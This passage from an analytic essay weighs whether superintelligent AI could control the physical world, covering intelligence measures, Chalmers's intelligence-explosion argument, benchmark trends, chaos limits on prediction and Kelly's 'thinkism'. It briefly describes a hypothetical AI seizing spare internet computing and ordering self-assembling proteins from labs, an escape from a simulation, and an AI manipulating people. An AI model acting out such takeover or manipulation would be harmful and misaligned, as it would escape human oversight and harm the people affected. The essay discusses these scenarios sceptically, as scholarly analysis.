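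IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but it would score very low on this measure because it does nothing else. A simple program that learned from reward in many environments would score higher.

No agent can score more than 1 on this measure, so an agent that scored 0.5 could at most double its score. The limit holds because V is never above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, as they do in any language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

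Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because finding K requires checking whether any shorter program also describes the environment. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. AIXI relies on the same calculation, so nobody can build it.

This ceiling damages Kurzweil's argument less than it seems to. The complicated environments people live in have tiny weights, so an enormous gain in practical ability might barely change Υ. The formula shows that intelligence can be a single number if someone decides how much each environment counts. But Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can depend on which computer runs the programs that define K. A single scale is therefore possible, contrary to Kelly's claim, though he is right that there is no obvious one.

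The no-free-lunch theorems seem to undermine the idea of general intelligence. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never repeat a guess do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so any method that does better than another on some problems does worse on others. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a sequence begins 010101, and one guesser expects the pattern to continue while another expects it to break. If every continuation is equally likely, each is right half the time.

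But this average gives the same weight to every possible world, and almost all of those worlds are noise. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of 1,000 bits can be described in 990 bits or fewer. In the actual world, days follow nights and dropped objects fall, so a mind that expects patterns to continue has an advantage. The theorems show that every intelligence depends on assumptions that suit its surroundings, and the AI researcher François Chollet cites them in arguing that intelligence is always fitted to a situation. But the theorems don't rule out one mind being better than another at every task in this world.

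### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

Kurzweil often measures progress toward intelligence in calculations per second. In a 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books, the American philosopher John Searle argued that more computing power brings a machine no closer to having a mind. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second without knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces. Searle wrote that a simulated brain no more thinks than a simulated stomach digests pizza.

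Searle distinguishes intelligence as a mental capacity, which he says no computer has, from a second sense in which a machine is intelligent if it gets results. Controlling matter requires only the second, and Searle grants for the sake of argument that computers will do everything Kurzweil says they will. His objection is therefore serious for people who hope to move their minds into computers, but it does not affect the strong reading.

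The Australian philosopher David Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour to avoid this dispute. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out Good's idea of an intelligence explosion step by step. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

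1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, but each premise is conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war or a decision not to proceed could stop them. Chalmers says in a footnote that a shortage of resources might count as such an obstacle or mean that the ability was never there. Anyone who holds the strong reading can't leave this open, because on that reading enough intelligence overcomes shortages.

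For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. Developers have since made most of their progress without copying brains, as Wood points out against Becker, so the premise no longer depends on brain simulation. The second premise relies on methods that people can extend. Programmers can usually improve a program or run it on faster hardware, whereas parents can't make cleverer children by refining how they conceive them.

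The explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on Good's reasoning that each machine can design a better one. This works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence, and Chalmers says that denying that the gains are proportionate may be the most promising way to resist his argument. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 74th will be more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no generation will be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

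Faster hardware could accelerate the process. If researchers need two years of work to double hardware speed, and the researchers are programs running on each new generation of hardware, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. If this pattern continued, speed would be infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics forbids this, but thinks the process might still run until it reached the physical limits.

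David Thorstad, also a philosopher, attacks the third premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may come to match people. But he doubts that their intelligence could keep growing so fast for so long, and he thinks that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. Fast growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the past growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

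Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish get caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He doesn't think cleverer researchers would avoid this decline, because the problems themselves get harder. Growth can also hit bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole computation runs at most ten times faster.

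### What exponential growth costs

Steady growth in computing has required increasing research effort. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad uses the figure as evidence that self-improving machines would face the same decline in research productivity.

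The figure is less discouraging than it looks. Transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times over those years, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If computers did the research, and doubling their capacity doubled the amount of research they could do, research effort would grow by more than the 14 percent needed and progress would accelerate. But this assumes that computing can replace everything else that chip research uses, including factories and test production runs. If those can't speed up too, they become one of Thorstad's bottlenecks.

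More computing also has to produce better results. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power had to grow exponentially to produce linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. How severe a limit this is depends on the unit. In chess ratings, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. But a weather forecaster who needs ten times the computing for each fixed reduction in error gets only a linear benefit.

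Kurzweil has said something similar about intelligence. When Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, he replied that intelligence rises by levels and that each new level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms. Exponentially growing effort therefore adds levels at a steady pace. Kurzweil thought this was enough to keep his 2029 date for human-level machines. But his account is hard to reconcile with his scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, because it implies that a thousandfold increase in computing doesn't multiply intelligence by a thousand.

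Becker argues that Kurzweil chose the milestones that make history appear to accelerate, and that exponential trends always flatten in the end. Kurzweil's best-known chart of milestones plots how long ago each one occurred, from the origin of life to the computer, against the time until the next one. The gaps on such a chart have to shrink, because an event that happened a thousand years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than a thousand years if the next event is also in the past. People also list more events from recent times, so a similar chart drawn in 1900 would probably have shown history speeding up towards 1900. In 2005 Kurzweil defended his choice of milestones with fifteen lists compiled by other people, but the compilers were also looking back from the present.

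Kurzweil's chart of computing speed per dollar is much better evidence, because it tracks something measurable. He agrees that each technology on it follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. But he replies to critics such as Becker that successive S-curves add up. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. If each new technology has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and they arrive at regular intervals, the total grows roughly exponentially even though each technology levels off. This explains the growth of computing in the twentieth century well, but it doesn't guarantee that another technology will arrive on time, and the limits Lloyd calculated mean the total must level off too.

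Wood thinks the shape of the curve hardly matters. When individual chips stop improving so quickly, engineers can connect more of them, design special chips for AI or find better algorithms. He thinks the important question is whether AI can improve enough to help design its successors. He is right that progress wouldn't stop when Moore's law ends. But Kurzweil's larger claims depend on the shape of the curve, since he gets 20,000 years of progress in one century only by assuming that the pace doubles every decade.

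### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent test scores leave little doubt that AI systems are improving quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 tests into an index of general capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the best model of December 2024 at about 142 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. By September 2026 the best score was 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

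Two harder tests show steeper rises. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. However, Epoch AI corrected the test between those dates and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.

ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the test was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reported a best score of 0.5 percent in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reported 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing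 the model's working memory.

Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on 17 tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. A weaker second factor separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but less good at vision and advanced mathematics.

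Shalizi's warning applies here too, because positive correlations produce a general factor whatever their cause. Epoch AI describes two possible causes. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything else, or developers may be working on many separate abilities because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. If the second explanation is right, progress can continue for a long time, but each improvement requires suitable data and computing.

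Nor do the numbers show how large the improvement was. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains why by looking at the formula behind Epoch's index:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model one unit below scores 27 percent and a model two units above scores 88 percent. Epoch chose this curve because it is conventional, and the choice determines how large a unit is. Other curves fit the data about as well and would change the distances between the models but mostly keep their order. So the rise from 150 to 167 means the newer model is better, but not that it is 11 percent more intelligent.

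Lewis compares Epoch's index with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch's index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's measure rises exponentially. Lewis argues that both graphs show the same progress with the vertical axis stretched differently, because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder. In METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, tasks of 719 minutes. If those minutes are read as a direct measure of capability, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

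These results are strong evidence against Kelly's suggestion that humans might already be near the maximum. They give much less support to the idea that intelligence brings power over matter, because computers can run and mark the tests. A program can check a FrontierMath answer, and an ARC-AGI-3 environment responds as soon as the model acts, so a developer can let a model practise on similar tasks millions of times. Nobody can run millions of drug trials or rocket launches. Test scores could therefore keep rising quickly while a model's ability to change anything outside the computer grew only as fast as people could build and test its designs.

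## Whether enough intelligence could predict the world

Anyone who acts now to bring about something later relies on a prediction. The engineers who aimed DART had to know where Dimorphos would be when the spacecraft arrived. If greater intelligence always made it possible to predict further ahead and in more detail, it would also bring more control. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case, an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. Nothing in the future or the past would be uncertain to it.

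Heninger and Johnson (2023) quote Laplace and disagree with him in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They argue that, because of chaos, even a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as physical law allows couldn't foresee many things people care about. The theory of computation adds two more obstacles. There may be no shortcut for predicting some processes, and some problems have too many possible answers to check.

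### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If someone measures the system's state with an error δ, the error in the forecast after a time t is roughly

δ × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the expression equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

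T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days. A million is about 2^20, so measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by 20 doublings, or about 40 days. Another 40 days would require another millionfold improvement. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

According to *Chaos at fifty* in Physics Today, physicists tacitly assumed until the nineteenth century that knowing roughly how a system starts is enough to know roughly how it ends up. Their success in predicting the motion of planets encouraged this assumption. Planetary orbits are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

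Heninger works through a much faster case in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. He imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and separated from the others by a gap L of 5 centimetres. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, the ball hits the curved edge at slightly the wrong point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The bounce doubles that difference in angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least

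d × 2L/R = 5d

An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, therefore grows to 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. A ball that should have hit the middle of a disk would miss it entirely.

Heninger adds that atomic precision is the best anyone could achieve even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know an object's position and velocity together. This is wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the principle allows a position accurate to about 10^-17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But when errors grow fivefold at every bounce, that extra precision extends the forecast by only ten bounces.

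### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Under the formula, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if their measurements are precise enough. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this isn't true of the atmosphere. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, those in a single cloud double faster, and those in the eddies below the clouds faster still. In the formula, λ rises as δ shrinks, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

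Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model follow smaller motions. But if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days, and the next halving adds half of that. However many times the forecasters halve the boxes, the total can't exceed

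7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Lorenz estimated that individual cumulus clouds can be predicted at most about an hour ahead, storm systems a few days ahead, and the largest weather patterns a few weeks ahead.

Lorenz's conclusion is more widely accepted than the model he drew it from. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the model is that it uses equations for two-dimensional flow. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the full equations of fluid motion have a finite horizon. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in the large patterns, rather than errors that spread up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. If so, forecasters could gain more from better measurements of the large patterns than Lorenz's argument suggests.

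Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from weather records for 1979 to 2015. They ran forecasts from the recorded state of the atmosphere at midnight and noon on every day of 2020, 732 starting points in all, and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again, repeating the process many times. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in such records.

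After this tuning, the error at day ten fell by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days for 61 of the starting points. Those forecasts of the large-scale pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the untuned ones until day 33. They argue that no starting state should have worked for so long if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks.

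But Vonich and Hakim chose the starting states with hindsight, using the same weather that GraphCast then "forecast", and nobody yet knows how to find such states in advance. Their changes to the starting states may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the record of the atmosphere. When they gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

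In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone for 36 dates in 2017 and tuned GraphCast itself. This cut the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got by tuning the starting state. Tuning the model separately for each day of the forecast cut it by 87 percent. A model with so much freedom to adjust can fit the weather it was tuned on without having predicted anything, and Vonich and Hakim say the result makes them less sure that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

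Such models may also be unable to test Lorenz's idea. Palmer describes an experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the starting errors a thousand times smaller. The tiny errors then grew very fast in physics-based models, as Lorenz expected, but not in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim found no such rapid growth in GraphCast either. They suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns in the real atmosphere, while Palmer thinks the AI models have never learned the relevant physics. Neither view gives much reason to expect forecasts of a particular storm a year ahead.

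### Processes without a shortcut

Even with perfect measurements, one would still have to compute what happens next. Some calculations have a shortcut. For example, one can add up every whole number from 1 to a million by multiplying a million by 1,000,001 and halving the result. The British physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. He calls this computational irreducibility.

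Wolfram's favourite example is a row of black and white cells that changes according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next colour depends on two conditions: whether the cell on its left is black, and whether the cell itself or the one on its right is black. If exactly one condition holds, the cell is black at the next step. When the row starts with a single black cell, the sequence of colours at that position soon looks like a series of coin tosses. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut to the later colours, so irreducibility was still a conjecture even for this rule.

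Kurzweil accepted irreducibility in his 2002 talk, but he objected that patterns like Wolfram's never develop into intelligent beings without evolution. He didn't explain how irreducibility fits with his claim that a civilisation could create any outcome it chooses.

Irreducibility does little to limit prediction when the computer is much faster than the process it simulates. A weather centre can simulate ten days of weather in about an hour. Irreducibility also applies to details more than to averages, since an engineer can calculate the pressure in a gas cylinder without following a single molecule. But Kurzweil's last stage, saturation, would remove the advantage in speed. If all the available matter were already computing about as fast as physics allows, there could be no faster computer to simulate it, so an intelligent universe could not predict its own thoughts in detail.

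### Too many routes to check

Suppose a lorry driver has to visit 82 towns, including her own, and wants the shortest round trip. For n towns there are

(n − 1)!/2

possible routes, where the exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers up to that one. Five towns give 12 routes. Eighty-two give about 2.9 × 10^120, nearly three times as many as the operations that, by Lloyd's estimate, the whole universe can have performed since the Big Bang. A computer a thousand times faster, which is a decade's progress at Kurzweil's rate, could add only one town in the same time.

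Good methods rule out enormous groups of routes at once instead of checking each one. In 2006, mathematicians used such methods to prove which route was the shortest through 85,900 points. No known method works quickly for every map, though, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

If the driver will accept a slightly longer route, the problem is far easier. A fast method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, provided that going direct is never longer than making a detour. Other methods usually do much better. For a map of 1.9 million towns around the world, researchers have found a route at most about 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible, which is close enough for most practical purposes.

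Approximation doesn't help when only an exact answer works. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values, and a guess with 250 of the bits right decrypts nothing. An intelligent spy would try to steal the key instead of guessing it. Even when a problem is too complex to solve, there may be another way to reach the same goal.

### Control without long forecasts

People can also sometimes get around the limits that chaos puts on prediction. AI Impacts uses pinball as its example of a task so hard that no intelligent being could do it well, but some people play it very well. Heninger explains that experts catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He concludes that players who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

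Critics on LessWrong, where Heninger also posted *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, think expert players refute him. Experts can't predict 12 bounces either, but they can keep the ball in play without doing so. One reviewer quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Even if that is an exaggeration, the criticism is right, because Heninger's calculation limits how far ahead anyone can predict a ball that nobody touches, and players repeatedly hit the ball.

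The same arithmetic shows how much feedback can do. If a machine could measure and adjust the ball's path to within a thousandth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error would grow to only five thousandths of a millimetre before the next adjustment. The machine could keep the ball between the disks for 12 bounces or 12 million with the same precision, because it would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead.

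Speed can therefore make up for a lack of foresight. One of the LessWrong critics mentions fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold in place a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The critic also cites Kapitza's pendulum, a rigid pendulum that balances upside down, without any measurement, if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

A controller can even take advantage of chaos. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, start from the fact that a chaotic system usually contains an infinite number of repeating patterns, called periodic orbits. All of them are unstable, so the system never follows one for long. Their method has four steps:

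1. Record the system's behaviour, find some of these orbits and choose the most useful one. This requires no equations for the system.
2. Measure how the system moves when it is close to that orbit, and how the orbit shifts when some adjustable setting, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system wanders close to the orbit by itself.
4. Change the setting just enough that the system's next pass falls on a path leading into the orbit. Repeat whenever it drifts.

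Small corrections are enough because the system is so sensitive. They let the controller choose among many different patterns and switch between them, whereas in a stable system a small change of setting has only a small effect. By the end of 1990, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two orbits at will.

The method also has limits that matter for the strong reading. It can only select from patterns that the system already contains. The smaller the permitted corrections, the longer the average wait before control begins, and a random disturbance too big for those corrections throws the system off its orbit, and the wait starts again. For the weather, the wait would be far too long to be practical. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that the winds over the Northern Hemisphere would take about 10^30 years to return close enough to an earlier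 state to match it within measurement error.

People can cope with the weather without controlling it. Forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and use the spread of the results to estimate how likely a flood or storm is. Palmer reports that aid agencies used to wait for the disaster but now send supplies as soon as its probability passes a preset threshold. Builders design a bridge for any storm likely to hit it in a century, which requires good statistics but not knowing when each storm will come. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change chaotically.

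*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, an essay on the forum, adds that an argument from chaos against powerful machines would also count against powerful humans, who live in the same chaotic world and have still reached the Moon. To show that machines couldn't do much better, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, and nobody has done so.

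Single neurons can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson suggest that if the brain as a whole magnifies tiny disturbances, even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how someone would respond to what it told them. They admit that nobody knows whether the brain does this. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replies that people manipulate each other all the time without being superintelligent. This is true, and a swindler only needs to know what most people tend to do. But another commenter points out that if a person's mind is chaotic, the influence may fade unless the manipulator keeps renewing it, so some time in the countryside might be enough to escape it.

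### Outcomes that still need foresight

Prediction is still essential when nobody can correct a mistake after acting. No intelligence could launch Heninger's ball so that its fiftieth bounce hit a chosen point, or release a puff of air today to make it rain on a chosen village a year from now. Physical law presumably permits both outcomes, and either might happen by luck. The strong reading fails in cases like these because nobody can collect the necessary information about the present.

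People can get most of what they want from prediction without long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. A couple planning an outdoor wedding next summer can hire a tent in case it rains, and a farmer who needs water in August can build a reservoir. Chaos sets no general limit on what intelligence can achieve when a goal allows for later corrections or for a design that works in any weather. But corrections require sensors and machinery close to the process, and someone must keep making them faster than errors grow.

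That requirement is hard to meet across the distances Kurzweil has in mind, where signals take centuries to arrive. Machines on a remote planet could manage its weather from day to day, but a distant civilisation couldn't supervise them closely. If the machines were as intelligent as Kurzweil expects, the civilisation also couldn't predict in detail what they would do.

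## Whether thinking can take the place of experiment

Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air, but nobody knows the corresponding rules for how a human cell ages, so anyone who wants to control ageing has to discover them first. Kurzweil's idea that fast enough minds could make a century of progress in an hour assumes they could make such discoveries mostly by thinking. Kevin Kelly named this assumption "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that title. In a later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he defines it as the mistaken belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems.

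Kelly imagines that an AI more intelligent than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He contrasts this with a scenario he quotes from people who expect a sudden singularity, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold a few hours later. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later FedEx delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines.

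The argument in *Thinkism* has four premises:

1. Nobody yet has the data needed to explain how cells age or what subatomic particles do in conditions that no one has tested.
2. Experiments produce such data, and thinking about what the data might be does not.
3. Many experiments take what Kelly calls calendar time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, however fast the scientist thinks.
4. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which again takes calendar time.

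Kelly concludes that a superintelligence would speed up science, perhaps greatly, but would make no instant discoveries. He goes too far when he adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. They might notice something new in the data from past collisions. Nobody can know how much is left to discover in existing data, so the first premise is partly a guess.

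### When the data fit two explanations

The second premise is much firmer, because evidence often fits more than one explanation. Philosophers call this underdetermination. For decades, doctors observed that people with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, in their blood had fewer heart attacks. At least two hypotheses could explain this:

- **A:** HDL protects the arteries.
- **B:** Something else, such as regular exercise, both raises HDL and protects the arteries.

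Bayes' rule gives the odds between A and B after seeing the data:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The last fraction compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the data. If both predicted the data equally well, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought A twice as likely as B before seeing the records would still think so afterwards. A more intelligent reader might start with better odds or think of a third hypothesis, but couldn't use those records to choose between A and B.

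The two hypotheses predict different outcomes if a drug raises HDL. Researchers gave a drug called evacetrapib or a placebo to about 12,000 people at high risk of heart disease. The results, published in 2017, were evidence against A. The drug more than doubled HDL, but over about two years, 12.9 percent of those who took it had a heart attack, a stroke or another event that the trial counted, compared with 12.8 percent of those on the placebo.

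Analysis of existing data had already pointed to the same conclusion. Some people inherit a gene variant that raises their HDL, and because the variant is passed on roughly at random, comparing carriers with other people is somewhat like running a trial. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues found that carriers of one such variant had heart attacks about as often as other people. A superintelligence could presumably find many more of these natural experiments in old records, but only if someone had already collected data that could distinguish between the hypotheses.

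### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument that people underestimate what a mind could learn from little data. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) describes an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and geniuses like Einstein are a thousand times more common. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at the Earth, sending one bit a second. After about four million bits, the flickering stops for ten years. People work out that the bits encode a picture, and by the time the third picture arrives, they have a fairly good theory of the physics of the senders' five-dimensional universe.

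Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might be only a hypothesis "under direct consideration" and not the leading one.

He accepts that one bit of evidence can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. But the first limit is high. Three webcam images might contain a megabyte of data, or eight million bits, which in principle could pick out one possibility from 2^8,000,000. The known laws of physics would fit into far fewer bits.

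The second limit matters more, as the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal showed in a 2023 LessWrong critique, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Most of the bits in a video of an apple have nothing to do with gravity, and later frames mostly repeat the earlier ones. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side fall straight down at the same rate, with no visible attraction between them. Someone who knew nothing about the Earth might take this as evidence against Newton's theory.

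The attraction between the apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.7 × 10^-11 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons

The gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one by about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but the conclusion is the same, since even a slight draught would move the apples much further. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s using lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from air currents, conditions that an ordinary video of apples would not reproduce.

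The evidence for general relativity is even harder to get. A video of a falling apple wouldn't show the bending of starlight that passes close to the Sun, or the drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century that Newton's theory couldn't explain. titotal also points out that the apple would fall the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship with no gravity. This is correct, but it also slightly supports Yudkowsky, because Einstein began from the same observation when developing general relativity.

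At the end of the critique, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so nobody could have correctly deduced either theory from the pictures.

Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly say that he claimed only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity. A mind that had explored enough geometry might well do so. But considering a theory as one possibility among many has little practical use. Engineers have to correct the clocks on navigation satellites by about 38 millionths of a second a day because of relativity, and a mind that had only considered the theory wouldn't know whether to make the correction.

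The people in *That Alien Message* also rely on experiments. To escape from what turns out to be a simulation, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. Then they persuade an alien to mix some vials of custom-made molecules. The story is therefore about needing fewer experiments than others would, which is more plausible than needing none.

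### Fewer, faster and smaller experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, argues for that more plausible claim. It accepts that science needs experiments and that someone must check simulations against reality, but disputes how many experiments it needs and how long they must take.

Part of the reply is that people have sometimes had the materials for an invention long before they had the idea. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything needed to make a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. People made lenses at least 2,700 years ago and took most of the time since then to combine them into microscopes. A cleverer civilisation might have had these ideas much sooner. These are good examples, but they are a selected group, because historians can easily list inventions that could have come earlier but can't list the ideas that people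 had early and that failed for lack of data.

In one psychology experiment, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was six pixels by seven and contained about 168 bits of information. *Think Twice* suggests that scientific breakthroughs might also need less information than people assume. But the participants had seen pictures of Napoleon before, so they needed only enough information to pick him out from the faces they already knew. Someone who had never seen a picture of him would have learned almost nothing about his appearance from those 168 bits.

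The reply then lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, learn more from each, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. One laboratory machine it describes tests 1,536 compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. To study falling objects, someone could drop a grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower. A superior mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

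All of this is plausible, and it weakens Kelly's third premise for chemistry and much of biology. It helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If a problem takes ten rounds and each round lasts a year, a million robots working in parallel will still need ten years. Mice live for two or three years, so a trial of a drug that might lengthen their lives takes about that long. The same trial in people would take decades.

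Researchers can shorten trials of life-extending drugs by measuring something that changes sooner, such as a chemical in the blood that tracks ageing. But they have to know that changing the chemical changes how long people live. Doctors used HDL cholesterol as this kind of measure for heart disease, and the drugs that raised it didn't prevent heart attacks. A superintelligence might choose its measures much better than doctors did, but it would still have to test them, and at first it could do that only with slow trials.

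The need for data is another problem for the strong reading, because it can keep a physically possible outcome out of reach for a long time even when the agent doesn't lack intelligence. A defender can answer that an intelligent agent would collect the data. That is often true, but collecting it takes instruments and time as well as thought.

### What AlphaFold showed

Kelly cited the rapid solution of protein folding as part of a fantasy, and AI has since solved much of the problem. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had known since the 1960s that the sequence of amino acids usually determines the shape, but finding the shape in a laboratory could take months or years.

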